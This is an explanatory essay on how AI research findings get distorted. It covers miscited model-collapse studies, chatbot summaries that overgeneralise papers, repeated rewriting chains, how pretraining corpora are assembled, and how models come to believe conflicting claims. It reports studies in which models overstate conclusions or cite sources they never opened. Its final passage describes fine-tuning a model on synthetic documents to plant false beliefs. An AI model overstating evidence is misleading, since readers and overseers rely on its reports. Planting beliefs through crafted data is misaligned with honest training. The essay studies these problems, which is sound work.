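*Nature* headlined its own news story "AI models fed AI-generated data quickly spew nonsense". Researchers citing the study also left out its conditions. *Compositionality and systematicity emerge from iterated learning in deep linear networks* cites the finding that repeated training on generated data "eventually leads to" worse performance, without mentioning that the real data had been removed. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) states that even a small proportion of synthetic data can cause collapse. The theoretical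 work behind that claim concerns a different effect. According to *Context Collapse* (2026), as little as 0.1% synthetic data can stop a model from improving further. A reader who combines the two results will conclude that a trace of AI text turns a model's output into nonsense, which neither study found.

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position: Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think* that the whole debate suffers from this kind of confusion. They found eight definitions of collapse in 28 papers, including any increase in error, an increase without limit, and the loss of rare cases. Two groups drew opposite conclusions from the same graph, in which an image model's error doubled and then levelled off. One counted any increase as collapse, while the other required the error to keep growing.

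Their main objection is that new AI text accumulates alongside the old human text instead of replacing it. Linear regression, a simple statistical model, shows why this matters. Each generation adds a new random error. If each generation's data replace the old data, the expected squared error after *n* generations is *n* times that of the first. If the data accumulate, the newest batch is only 1/*n* of the total, so its error shrinks to 1/*n* and the square of that error to 1/*n*². The sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.645, so the expected squared error never rises by more than 65%, however many generations follow.

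Schaeffer and colleagues conclude that synthetic text on the web is unlikely to make future models useless, but they expect models to lose some rare cases, which could particularly harm minorities. They don't know how fast this will happen. Their forecast is an informed judgement by one side of the debate. It depends on which studies they consider realistic, and some of the team had co-written the work on accumulating data.

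Later theory mostly supports them on the central point. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) proves that collapse is inevitable in a simple model if synthetic data fully replace real data, but finds that keeping even 1% real data changes the outcome. In *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026), a model can learn from synthetic data alone without collapsing if its source is stable. Developers also now produce synthetic text on purpose. *NeMo Data Designer* (2026) describes a tool for making such data and cites a guide to generating trillions of tokens of it.

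There is still no agreed definition of collapse, according to *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* (2025). The original experiment remains good evidence that a small model degrades when it learns repeatedly from its own output and sees no real text, but it is poor evidence that AI text on the web will wreck frontier models. Some recent papers cite the debate carefully. *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon* (2026), for example, notes that collapse depends on how the synthetic data were made and how much human data remains.

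### Should conferences publish refutations?

Most AI researchers publish at conferences, and unlike journals, conferences generally have no way to correct or retract accepted papers. In *Machine Learning Conferences Should Establish a "Refutations and Critiques" Track* (2025), Schaeffer, Kazdan and others propose a special track for critiques. Conferences would review critiques by standards specific to them, involve the criticised authors and link each accepted critique to the original paper. The track would cover failed replications and also reproducible results that are presented misleadingly, for which Schaeffer, Kazdan and others give model collapse as an example.

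Some researchers argue that critics currently have to use blogs and social media, where the author with more followers may win the argument. Formal critiques can also go unnoticed. One critique of a well-known paper, published in a less traditional journal, has 2% as many citations as the original.

One objection to the track is that good critiques already get into the main conferences, and one has even won an award. Schaeffer and colleagues reply that reviewers are often indifferent to the paper being criticized, or connected to its authors. Another objection is that the track would attract nitpicking and personal attacks. Schaeffer and colleagues hope to prevent this by accepting only critiques that are rigorous, constructive and about something important.

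Refutations can also be wrong. Schaeffer and colleagues mention a critique of a method for making image classifiers harder to fool. The critics later found errors in their own experiments and had to revise their claims. Schaeffer and colleagues also make a slip in their own proposal, which says the *Nature* study trained new models "exclusively" on the latest model's output, although one test kept 10% of the real text. The criticised authors would probably have caught this, which is a good argument for involving them.

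Researchers may not cite the refutations, which is a more serious problem. In Greenberg's network they ignored data critical of the claim, and *Affirmative citation bias in scientific myth debunking* describes a similar bias against criticism of entrenched claims. A prominent link from the original paper to the critique would probably help more than the prestige of a separate track, because people would see it when they looked up the source.

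The track would do little about Bowman's main example, however. Jia and Liang's paper was correct, so there was nothing in it to refute. The mistake was in the sentences that cited it, and reviewers are best placed to notice such mistakes before publication. Fang and colleagues interviewed 12 reviewers and surveyed 203 researchers with reviewing experience in AI and human-computer interaction. The interviewees checked citations selectively and gave the task low priority. The 2026 guidelines of four leading AI conferences didn't explain how to check that a source supports a claim, and only one of the four explicitly encouraged reviewers to look up citations.

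## What do language models change when they summarise a paper?

Readers can ask a chatbot to summarise a paper when they want to check a citation without reading it all. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) examined 4,900 of these summaries from ten models in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*. They began in January 2024 with GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 Turbo, LLaMA 2 70B and Claude 2. In March 2025 they added ChatGPT-4o, ChatGPT-4.5, LLaMA 3.3 70B, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek. Newer models have since replaced all ten.

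The material was 200 abstracts, half from leading medical journals and half from journals such as *Nature* and *Science* that cover many fields, plus 100 full medical articles. Not every model got all of it. Two people coded the conclusions of each text as restricted or generalised. A conclusion counted as generalised if it did any of the following:

- described a whole category without saying how many of its members it meant ("parental warmth is protective");
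- put a result in the present tense, so that it no longer referred only to the people studied;
- recommended an action, such as using a treatment.

Some of these changes matter more than others. One abstract reported that caffeinated coffee "did not result in significantly more" of a certain kind of irregular heartbeat, and ChatGPT-3.5 wrote that coffee "does not significantly increase" such heartbeats. Few readers would act differently because of that change. But another summary left out details that a doctor might well need. A trial found that two weekly doses of the drug dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. LLaMA 3.3 called the drug "an effective and safe treatment option", without mentioning the doses or the 26 weeks.

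The main measure is the number of generalised summaries minus the number of generalised originals. Of the 100 medical abstracts, 20 were already generalised. The table shows the difference for each model under three prompts. One only asked for a summary, one also told the model to work step by step, and one told it not to introduce any inaccuracies.

| Model | Simple request | Step by step | No inaccuracies |
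|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | +14 | +17 | +26 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | +30 | +30 | +36 |
| LLaMA 2 70B | +31 | – | – |
| Claude 2 | −1 | – | – |
| ChatGPT-4o | +45 | +55 | +60 |
| ChatGPT-4.5 | +21 | – | – |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | +69 | +56 | +73 |
| DeepSeek | +26 | +48 | +67 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | +11 | +19 | +4 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | +20 | – | – |

The abstract gives a range of 26% to 73% for only DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and LLaMA 3.3. It says this happened even when the prompt asked for accuracy, but the 26% comes from the simple request. With the accuracy prompt, the range for those three models was 60% to 73%.

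Asking for accuracy roughly doubled the odds of a generalised conclusion across the models, although the confidence interval runs from 1.1 to 3.3 times. Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet improved. Peters and Chin-Yee suggest the prompt may work like telling someone not to think of a pink elephant, but they did not test this.

Nearly all the increase came from the medical journals, where authors tend to report results in the past tense. In the other half of the sample, 88 of 100 abstracts were already generalised, and GPT-4 Turbo's summaries raised that only to 91. The newer models summarised only medical texts, so their rates may not carry over to AI papers, where Gringras and Salahshoor estimate that about half of abstracts already draw conclusions about language models in general.

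Peters and Chin-Yee also compared summaries of the full articles with those in *NEJM Journal Watch*, where medical experts summarise new studies for other experts. The odds of a generalised conclusion were 4.85 times as high for the models (95% interval 3.06 to 7.70). Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, and they grow much faster than the chance itself, so the usual paraphrase, "nearly five times as likely", overstates the difference. For LLaMA 3.3's summaries of abstracts, the odds ratio was 39, while the share of generalised texts rose less than fivefold, from 20% to at most 93%. The human comparison covered only GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek, and *Journal Watch* sets a high standard. University press officers would probably have been easier to match, since Sumner and colleagues found that their releases were often exaggerated.

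### A press release about exaggeration

The study's own press release, *Prominent chatbots routinely exaggerate science findings, study shows*, which Press-News.org (2025) reposted, opens by saying that models like ChatGPT and DeepSeek "produce inaccurate conclusions in up to 73% of cases". Peters and Chin-Yee measured whether the summaries' conclusions were broader than the papers', not whether they were inaccurate. "Statins reduce the risk of heart attacks" is broader than the result of any one trial, but it is true. They did not judge whether the broader claims were warranted, and they note that science often needs such claims. Their coding would also miss a summary that was no broader than the paper but got a number wrong. The share of summaries that were inaccurate could therefore be higher or lower than 73%.

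The figure comes from LLaMA 3.3 with the accuracy prompt, on 100 medical abstracts, not from either model in the sentence. With the same prompt and abstracts, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's figure was 4%. The sentence is in the present tense and doesn't say how many models it covers, so it would count as generalised under the study's own rules. The next sentence of the release correctly describes the result as most of the models drawing broader conclusions.

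Utrecht University's *Most leading chatbots routinely exaggerate science findings* repeats the claim about inaccurate conclusions, but also quotes Peters as saying that six of the ten models exaggerated systematically and that the differences were often subtle. The headline of Live Science's *AI chatbots oversimplify scientific studies and gloss over critical details* adds that the newest models are "especially guilty", but ChatGPT-4.5, OpenAI's newest model in the study, did better than GPT-4 Turbo. *The Prompt Engineering Report Distilled* (2025), a guide for life scientists, lists Claude 3.7 Sonnet among the tested models before citing the fivefold difference from human writers, although that comparison included no Claude model.

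### Do current models still do this?

A follow-up by Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues (2026), *Generics in science communication*, asked 432 people, ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.1 to rate research conclusions in different wordings and to choose the wording that best reports a statistically significant, medium-sized effect. Only 6% of the people chose the bare generic, "XYZ is an effective treatment", but ChatGPT-5 chose it in 52% of its answers. Most people chose "This study suggests", as did DeepSeek in most of its answers. ChatGPT-5's answers fit the earlier result for ChatGPT, but the follow-up did not repeat the summary test, and models may not word a summary the way they choose a sentence from a list.

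The best evidence on recent models concerns a harder task, writing a report from many sources. In *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents*, Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett (2026) used a language model to compare the main conclusions of such reports with the documents they cited. It rated about a quarter of the conclusions from two GPT-5.6 models as materially stronger than the evidence, about half of those from Claude Opus 5.5, and 85% to 93% of those from Gemini Deep Research. These figures are rough, because a human annotator agreed with only 62% of a sample of such verdicts, but they suggest that Peters and Chin-Yee's advice to use Claude for summaries may be out of date.

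For *SciZoom* (2026), two annotators checked 223 machine-written statements of what papers had contributed and found 91.7% fully supported by the paper and none unsupported. This was an easier test, because a contribution is often a new method or dataset, which is harder to overgeneralise than a trial result. Models from 2025 and 2026 thus seem to invent little when given the paper, but still often overstate its conclusions. None of these tests gives a current equivalent of the 26% to 73%.

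### What happens when models summarise summaries?

One model's summary can become another's source, for example when an aggregator condenses a news story that a model wrote from an abstract. Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026), in *Lost Before Translation*, simulated this with Gemini 3.0 Flash. They invented a 195-word news article about a city's plan to renovate its libraries and marked 26 details in it. They gave the model the article and told it to share "the important parts" with the next AI agent. A fresh copy then received only the first copy's message and the same instruction, and so on for 100 steps. They ran the chain 100 times.

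On average, 8.8 of the 26 details survived. Most of the losses came in the first 20 steps, after which the number levelled off. Names, the place and the cost lasted best, while percentages, quotations and hedges disappeared quickly. Some loss was inevitable because the instruction asked for a selection, but the lost details are the kind a reader needs to judge a research finding. People who read the final versions of texts in these experiments found them more credible than the originals and remembered fewer facts.

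In another of their experiments, texts that began with different degrees of certainty all moved towards moderate confidence. *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game* (2024) measures this kind of pull by fitting a straight line, *y* = *a* + *bx*, to many chains, where *x* is the value of some property at the start of a chain and *y* is its value at the end. A text that starts at *a*/(1 − *b*) will end where it began, and the strength of the pull towards that point is 1 − *b*. For example, if certainty runs from 0 to 10, with *a* = 4 and *b* = 0.2, the resting point is 5 and the strength is 0.8. A text that starts at 9 ends at 5.8, and one that starts at 1 ends at 4.2, so repeated rewriting would make a firm result sound less certain and a speculative one sound more certain.

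Wording can also settle when a model rewrites a text repeatedly. *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that 15 rounds of paraphrasing led to a few recurring versions of a text. In *Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models* (2026), repeated rewriting typically led to a fixed text or a short cycle if the model always picked the likeliest next word. A text that has stopped changing may still be wrong.

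How much repeated processing distorts a text depends on the task and the model. Mohamed, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *LLM as a Broken Telephone*, had small models translate English texts into other languages and back 100 times. The texts lost few facts when translated through French, but through Thai, a story about a lorry driver fined because his load had damaged a car became one about a car that received $50,000 in compensation after hitting a rock. In the most complicated chain, with four languages besides English and two models, the factual accuracy score fell to 0.054 out of 1 after ten rounds and 0.04 after 100, so nearly all the damage came in the first ten rounds. When the models rephrased texts in English, the losses had not clearly stopped after 100 rounds.

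Larger models do better but still accumulate errors. In *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026) gave 19 models pairs of editing tasks where the second task should exactly undo the first, such as splitting a set of accounts into several files and merging them again. Any difference from the original is an error. The three best models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, lost an average of 18% of the content after ten edits and 25% after 20. These edits are more demanding than a summary, and all three models are from early 2026 or before.

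Repeated rewriting can add hedges as well as remove them. In *Loop-Back Authority in LLM Agent Teams* (2026), a writer model revised its drafts for a manager model, and hedges rose from about 3.5 to 5.4 per 1,000 words while the substance barely changed. Repetition also distorts human summaries. In *Message Distortion in Information Cascades* (2019), people who summarised one another's summaries of studies lost more information than a control group did, especially about outcomes and conclusions.

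### Pages made from abstracts

Some websites and newsletters publish machine-written summaries of new papers, as PulseAugur did with the audit by Gringras and Salahshoor. Abstracts suit them because they are short and, on arXiv, free for anyone to reuse. Zorcic, Bartsch and colleagues (2026), in *Trial Files*, describe a medical newsletter of this kind. Their software finds new randomised trials in five leading journals, and a language model summarises the abstracts for doctors. More than 100 new randomised trials come out every day, so doctors have an obvious use for it. Nobody seems to have counted how many such websites and newsletters exist, or how many rely on abstracts alone.

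A page that relies on a paper's abstract adopts the abstract's tone. In *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?*, Thelwall (2026) had a language model rate how strongly about 14,000 articles in eight journals stated their main result. In six of the journals, including one on electronics, the claim was weakest in the discussion section and stronger in the abstract and conclusion. Thelwall did not compare the ratings with human ones, because he wanted to know how a language model would read the text. He also did not test whether summaries made from abstracts are overconfident, though they probably are.

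### Which instructions help?

Singha Roy and colleagues ran the most useful test of remedies. When the models had web search, Claude Sonnet 5 opened only 2% of the documents it cited and GPT-5.6 Luna opened 19%. For the rest, they mostly relied on search-result snippets. The researchers then gave the models the full texts, instructions to match their claims to the evidence, or both. The table shows the share of conclusions that were materially too strong, for 61 questions.

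| What the model received | GPT-5.6 Luna | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Web search | 29% | 61% |
| Web search and instructions | 26% | 44% |
| Full texts | 23% | 51% |
| Full texts and instructions | 12% | 25% |

Combining the full text with the instructions more than halved the problem for both models. The same language model judged all four conditions, so the differences between conditions are more reliable than the absolute levels. Instructions work better with the full text, probably because a model can't restore a limitation that is missing from its input.

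A list of required details also seems to work better than a general request for accuracy. In *Feasibility and impact of a large language model pipeline*, GPT-4o rewrote the abstracts of surgical trials using the text of each trial and a 14-item reporting checklist. The abstracts became more complete on every item, including harms and how patients were assigned to treatments. Peters and Chin-Yee had found that the same model overgeneralised very often. But an abstract can include every required detail and still end with too broad a conclusion.

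The evidence for other remedies is thinner. Peters and Chin-Yee found that the odds of a generalised conclusion were 76% lower at a temperature of 0 than at 0.7 (temperature controls how randomly a model chooses words), but many chatbots don't let users change this setting. They also recommend asking for the past tense, but did not test this. Mohamed and colleagues found that low temperatures and stricter prompts preserved more facts, but they tested only one small model on 30 texts. Asking for minimal edits may not be enough, since in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026), GPT-5 mini shifted the meaning of essays more than human revisers did even when prompted this way.

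A separate check afterwards looks more promising. In *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old*, Zyskind (2026) found that current GPT and Claude models often overstated how closely a cited paper answered a research question. When he asked the same models to check each paper on its own, with the full text when available, they rejected 31 of 34 such overstatements about papers cited for newly published questions.

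## Which versions of a finding end up in training data?

When a model answers from memory, without the paper to check a claim against, it depends on whichever versions of the finding its developers collected for pretraining. The invented study of GPT-4o mini exists in at least four versions: the full paper, the abstract page, news stories and machine-written summaries.

*Olmo 3* (2025) is one of the most detailed accounts of how a research group built a pretraining corpus. It comes from the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit that releases its models along with their training data. The institute started with 252.6 billion web documents and used about 3 billion of them, or just over 1%.

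### What can crawlers reach?

The first step is crawling, in which a program follows links and saves the pages it finds. Most open corpora start from Common Crawl, a public archive of more than 250 billion pages. Website owners can list unwelcome crawlers in a file called robots.txt. Crawlers can ignore the file, but *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* (Bouchaud and Ramaciotti, 2025) cites tests in which those of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Common Crawl obeyed it.

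Of the million most visited websites, 9.5% block Common Crawl. News sites block AI crawlers far more often, especially the reputable ones. *Is Misinformation More Open?* (Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao, 2025) compared news sites that a rating organisation considered reputable with sites it considered sources of misinformation. Among sites with a robots.txt file, 60.0% of the reputable ones completely blocked at least one AI crawler, compared with 9.1% of the misinformation sites. The figure for reputable sites had been 23% in September 2023. In IPTC's *AI preferences and opt-out signals*, a tracker of about 500 publishers, 41.3% block Common Crawl, while about half block no AI crawler.

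When a newspaper blocks crawlers, later crawls miss its own story but can still collect retellings of it on other sites. If the newspaper named GPT-4o mini and an aggregator didn't, the corpus may get only the version without the model's name. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that outlets rated high for factual reporting supplied 0.46% of the text in a 2020 release of FineWeb, a large corpus made from Common Crawl, and 0.26% in a 2025 release. Blocking may not be the only cause of this drop, since the web itself changed over those years.

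AI bots can collect news coverage of a finding more easily than the full paper. According to MediaPost's *Swatting The Bots*, the security company ImmuniWeb found that 74% of top academic journals block AI bots. Many papers are also behind a paywall, although the open-access share of new articles reached 61% in 2025, according to Hook's *The machine use of human beings* (2026). AI researchers usually post their papers on arXiv, so these barriers probably matter most for papers that test AI in fields such as medicine.

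When a crawler can't read a paper, it may still find open papers that cite it. Hook calculates that 44% of subscription articles published since 1945 are cited by at least one open article. He treats this as an optimistic limit on what a machine can learn about them, because a citation may pass on very little. His example is a physics paper from 2000 about a new kind of composite material. A reader could work out from the early citing sentences what the researchers had built and that others disputed the interpretation, but not the frequencies at which the material worked. Two of the citations also credited the paper with a demonstration that came a year later, in a different paper.

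### Abstracts, full texts and lost tables

Abstracts get into training corpora more easily than full papers, partly because of copyright. *The Common Pile v0.1* (Kandpal, Lester et al., 2025) describes a corpus made up only of public-domain and openly licensed text. arXiv lets anyone reuse abstracts, so the corpus includes about 2.5 million of them, but it includes only the 321,336 full papers found under an open licence. For roughly seven papers in eight, the arXiv part of the corpus contains only the abstract.

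The same imbalance exists in Soldaini and Lo's *peS2o* (2023), a set of academic texts from the search engine Semantic Scholar. It has 30.6 million abstracts and 8.2 million full texts, so at least 22 million papers appear only as abstracts. The full texts still make up 86% of the words, because they average about 4,400 words each and the abstracts about 190. Training on this set therefore exposes a model to plenty of scientific prose, but only to the summary of most findings.

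The next step, text extraction, turns web pages and PDFs into plain text. News stories lose little because they are continuous prose, though a date printed outside the main text may be removed along with the menus. Papers lose more. Soldaini and Lo removed all figures, tables and references from the full texts. *Olmo 3* dropped any PDF that was more than 30% tables or more than 20% numbers. AI researchers often put model versions, settings and scores in tables, so a corpus can contain the "full text" of a study without the details needed to interpret it.

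### Why doesn't duplicate removal remove retellings?

The web is full of copies, and training repeatedly on the same text wastes computing power. For *Olmo 3*, removing exact copies cut 38.7 billion documents to 12.8 billion, and removing near-copies cut those to 9.8 billion. From each group of near-copies, the builders kept the one that Common Crawl had saved most recently, so an aggregator's repost can replace the original story.

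Near-copies have to share most of their wording. For FineWeb, Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024), in *The FineWeb Datasets*, used a common method called MinHash. It splits each document into overlapping runs of five words. The similarity *s* of two documents is the number of runs they share, divided by the number of different runs in the two combined. Comparing every pair directly would take too long, so the method computes 112 short fingerprints per document. Each fingerprint matches between two documents with probability *s*. The fingerprints form 14 groups of eight, and two documents count as duplicates if all eight match in at least one group. The probability of this is

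1 − (1 − *s*⁸)¹⁴.

The method catches 92% of pairs with a similarity of 0.8, about 5% of those at 0.5, and fewer than one in 20,000 of those at 0.2.

Two articles about the same study, each written in the journalist's own words, usually share little more than names and quotations. Even the abstract sentence "LLMs fail at clinical diagnosis" and the headline "AI fails at clinical diagnosis" share no run of five words. Kandpal and colleagues required even more overlap, removing a document only if it shared more than 90% of its 20-word runs with another. These deduplication methods work as intended, because a reworded story is new text, but they don't detect when forty articles rest on one experiment.

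Some exact copies also survive. When building FineWeb, Penedo and colleagues first removed duplicates across all 96 of their Common Crawl snapshots at once. This deleted up to 90% of the oldest snapshots, and the text it kept was worse than the text it deleted, with more adverts and lists of keywords. Removing duplicates only within each snapshot produced better models, so a news story that stays online for years can appear in FineWeb once for every snapshot that includes it.

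### Filtering, mixing and rewriting

Quality filters start with simple rules about length, repetition and symbols. One rule in *Dolma* (Soldaini, Kinney and colleagues, 2024), an earlier corpus from the Allen Institute, deletes paragraphs that don't end in punctuation. This would remove most headlines but keep the stories under them.

Many developers then score pages with a trained classifier. For *Olmo 3*, the classifier's training examples of good text included answers from a Reddit forum for simple explanations and logs of ChatGPT conversations. A clear summary of a study, even one written by a chatbot, probably resembles these examples more than a dry but careful news report does. Olmo 3's developers discarded the lowest-scoring pages and repeated the best up to seven times. For FineWeb-Edu, a subset of FineWeb, a language model rated half a million snippets for educational value, and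 a smaller model was trained to predict those ratings. Neither score measures whether a page reports its source correctly.

Developers also choose how much of each kind of text to use, and their choices differ enormously.

| Training mix | Academic text | General web pages |
|---|---|---|
| Dolma | 2.3% | 81.0% |
| Common Pile | 34.4% | 8.7% |
| Olmo 3 | 14.4% | 76.1% |

Dolma has more text from Reddit than from academic papers. The Common Pile mix repeats most of its academic sources six times. News makes up only 0.04% of that mix because few news sites use open licences.

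For *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) filtered out text about AI to study its effect on models' behaviour. Their list of terms flagged 9.30% of a web corpus. The list also covered fiction and general discussion, so reports of research findings must make up a smaller share.

Finally, language models rewrite some of the material. After the main pretraining, the *Olmo 3* models went through a shorter stage on 100 billion tokens, about 58% of which came from sources the builders label as synthetic. Many of these sources contain mathematics or code, but others turn Reddit posts and Wikipedia articles into questions and answers. A model rewriting a news story about the invented study this way might produce "Can AI diagnose patients?" with the answer "No", and omit the name of the tested model. Kandpal and colleagues avoided datasets written by language models, but a machine-written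 summary on an ordinary website could still end up in their data.

### What is unknown about closed models?

Penedo and colleagues note that developers often treat the way they select pretraining data as a trade secret. Soldaini and colleagues found that the makers of GPT-4, PaLM 2 and Claude had disclosed little or nothing about their pretraining data, not even the size of the corpus. Anthropic has since listed the kinds of data it uses, but not their proportions. Outsiders therefore don't know how much academic text the leading models are trained on, how much of it is abstracts, which sources the developers repeat, or how much of the training text was rewritten by other models.

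Closed models may also have better sources than open ones. According to Bouchaud and Ramaciotti, the Wall Street Journal, the Washington Post and Le Monde admit OpenAI's crawlers under licensing deals while blocking others. They also point out that some sites block the crawler that collects training data but not the one that fetches a page when a user asks about it. If the company trains on its users' conversations, text from those pages can end up in the corpus. The open corpora are good evidence of what standard methods do to a finding, but they can't show how often a condition appears in the data behind a particular commercial model.

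### How often does a condition appear?

An example with invented numbers shows how these steps combine. Suppose the full paper reports its result twice, each time stating that the researchers tested GPT-4o mini without reasoning or tools. Forty short retellings give the result without that condition. If the corpus contains the paper and each retelling once, the condition appears in 2 of 42 mentions of the result, or 4.8%. If it contains *r* copies of the paper and one of each retelling, the share is 2*r*/(2*r* + 40).

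| What the corpus contains | Mentions with the condition | All mentions | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| The paper and all 40 retellings, once each | 2 | 42 | 4.8% |
| The retellings only | 0 | 40 | 0% |
| The paper seven times, the retellings once | 14 | 54 | 25.9% |
| The paper once, the retellings seven times | 2 | 282 | 0.7% |
| The paper once, and 11 retellings because 30 of the 40 were copies of one story | 2 | 13 | 15.4% |
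| The retellings only, but 10 of them state the condition | 10 | 40 | 25.0% |

Repeating the paper in the training data raises the share of mentions that include the condition, but that share would reach half only if the paper appeared 20 times. Ten careful retellings raise it almost as much as seven copies of the paper, even if the paper itself is missing. The wording of the abstract therefore matters a great deal, because most retellings start from it.

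The real share could be lower, because papers also repeat their main result without its conditions, for instance in the introduction. And a share of 5% doesn't mean that a model's output will include the condition 5% of the time, since repetition is only one influence on that output.

### Why do the newest results have the least text?

Developers stop collecting text months before they release a model. The web pages used to train *Olmo 3* end in December 2024, about a year before the report on the model came out. A single cutoff date can hide that some sources are much older. The model's copy of Wikipedia is from March 2023, the month OpenAI released GPT-4, and its special collection of arXiv papers ends in April 2023.

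Text about a finding also takes time to build up. If two findings each attract ten mentions a year, a three-year-old finding has thirty at the training cutoff and a month-old one has about one. The difference is smaller for results that make headlines at once, but citations are slow. Hook found that researchers most often cite papers from two years earlier. For subscription articles published in 2020, the median wait for a first citation in an open article was a year. Thin coverage of recent months may help explain why Anthropic considers Claude Sonnet 4.5's knowledge reliable only up to six months before its training data ends.

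The research itself also lags behind the models it studies. Bin Tareaf and colleagues found an average lag of about eighteen months in medicine, so even the newest medical papers available to a model with a May 2026 cutoff will mostly be about models from around late 2024.

Blocking adds to the imbalance because it doesn't remove pages that Common Crawl has already saved. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that over 20% of the text FineWeb-Edu had gathered before 2024 came from pages that Common Crawl is now blocked from crawling. A corpus can therefore include a newspaper's 2022 article about GPT-3 but not its 2026 article about a current model. *Consent in Crisis* (2024) predicted that such restrictions would push training data towards older content. It also found that robots.txt restricted only about 5% of the text in C4, an older web corpus, while terms of service restricted nearly 45%. The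 loss of recent text would be much larger if developers honoured the terms as well.

A training cutoff can also fall between a finding and its update. Claude Opus 4.7's training data runs to January 2026, so it can include many reports that AI slowed the programmers in METR's study by 19%, but not the follow-up METR published in February.

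## How does a model form a belief from conflicting text?

A training corpus can contain both the claim "AI cannot diagnose patients" and a report that a later model diagnosed them well. In pretraining, a model can learn both claims and give each some probability without having to resolve the conflict. But when a user asks whether AI can diagnose patients, the model usually gives one answer.

A model's "belief" here means what it consistently asserts and relies on across tasks, and implies nothing about inner experience. Which of two conflicting claims the model comes to believe might depend on how often the training data states each one, whether the documents that state it agree with each other, how plausible it is given everything else the model has learned, and how reliable its sources look.

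### Does the more common claim win?

Researchers can compare a model's answers with its training data only if that data is public. Kang and Choi (2023), in *Impact of Co-occurrence on Factual Knowledge of Large Language Models*, used GPT-J and three smaller models, all trained on an open corpus called the Pile. They gave the models unfinished sentences about simple facts, such as who owns a company, and counted how many documents in the Pile mentioned the subject together with each possible answer.

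GPT-J often chose a word that appeared with the subject more often than the right answer did. For example, it completed "Bell Labs is owned by" with Google instead of Nokia. Bell Labs appears with Google in 5,167 documents and with Nokia in 1,744. Overall, 38% of GPT-J's wrong answers were of this kind. The share reached 95% for facts whose right answer was rarest, though some of that rise is automatic, because a rare answer has more words ranked above it. Kang and Choi also tried a method that simply picked, from a short list of suitable answers, the one found most often with the subject. It got about 60% of the facts right, as many as GPT-J did with the same list.

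GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 also did worse on rare facts, although Kang and Choi had to substitute the Pile's counts for those models' undisclosed training data. All these models are now old. The counts also measure how often words appear together rather than how often a claim is made, since a document can mention Bell Labs and Google without saying that one owns the other. Zhang, Li and Wu argue in *Co-occurrence is not Factual Association in Language Models* that models have trouble with this distinction too, because fine-tuning (training a finished model further on a smaller set of text) tends to teach them which words go together instead of the fact that connects them. *LLMs are Frequency Pattern Learners in Natural Language Inference* (2025) reports that models are also sensitive to word frequency when they judge whether one sentence follows from another, and more so after fine-tuning.

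Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, directly tested how the frequency of competing claims affects which one a model favors. He trained small models from scratch on mathematics problems with both correct and incorrect solutions. In some corpora, every incorrect solution followed the same false rule. When correct and incorrect solutions were equally common in these corpora, the models had no real preference. When 60% of the solutions were incorrect, the models gave the incorrect solution the higher probability in 72% of pairs. At 80%, they did so in 90% of pairs.

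The correct solutions did better when each incorrect one contained a different, random error. Krestnikov measured this by the share of probability that a model gives to the correct solution out of all the solutions his program could have produced:

share = *P*(correct) / (*P*(correct) + sum of *P*(each incorrect solution)).

If a model only reproduced the frequencies in its training data, and that data had *K* incorrect solutions for every correct one, it would give the correct solution 1/(*K* + 1) of the time. Models with 86 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) gave the correct solution more often than that.

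| Random errors per correct solution | Share if the model only copied frequencies | Measured share |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.0% | 56.3% |
| 2 | 33.3% | 44.9% |
| 4 | 20.0% | 36.1% |

The advantage is modest, but scattering the errors also makes each wrong answer less likely. If half of all mentions of a fact are right and the wrong ones all agree, the right and wrong answers are tied at 50% each. If the wrong ones are spread evenly over ten answers, each wrong answer has 5%, and the right one is easily the most likely answer for the model to give. When Krestnikov had his 86-million-parameter models write out solutions, those trained with random errors got 52.8% right, compared with 35.5% for those trained with a single false rule.

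Retellings of AI findings often err in the same direction. Forty articles that all say "AI" instead of "GPT-4o mini" resemble a consistent false rule more than random errors, so they should reinforce each other. This is an extrapolation from arithmetic, but Krestnikov also saw no filtering of consistent errors in Wikipedia text after replacing every "France" with "Japan" and every "Paris" with "Tokyo". His largest models had about three billion parameters, far fewer than commercial ones. In an exception he can't explain, the correct solution kept a small advantage when a false rule changed only the first multiplication in a problem.

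Krestnikov first explained his results by compression, the idea that a model favours answers it can store compactly. He withdrew that explanation when two of his own experiments failed to support it, but it is still in the paper's title, and people who cite the paper after reading only the title will repeat it.

### How do invented facts take hold?

*Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) studied belief in a much larger model, Llama 3.3 70B, by teaching it false claims, such as that cakes should bake at 450°F instead of 350°F. For each claim, the researchers described a world in which it was true, in several paragraphs with supporting details. A language model then wrote tens of thousands of documents set in that world, such as news articles, textbook passages and academic papers. The researchers fine-tuned Llama on 40,000 of these documents, mixed with 40,000 ordinary web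 pages.

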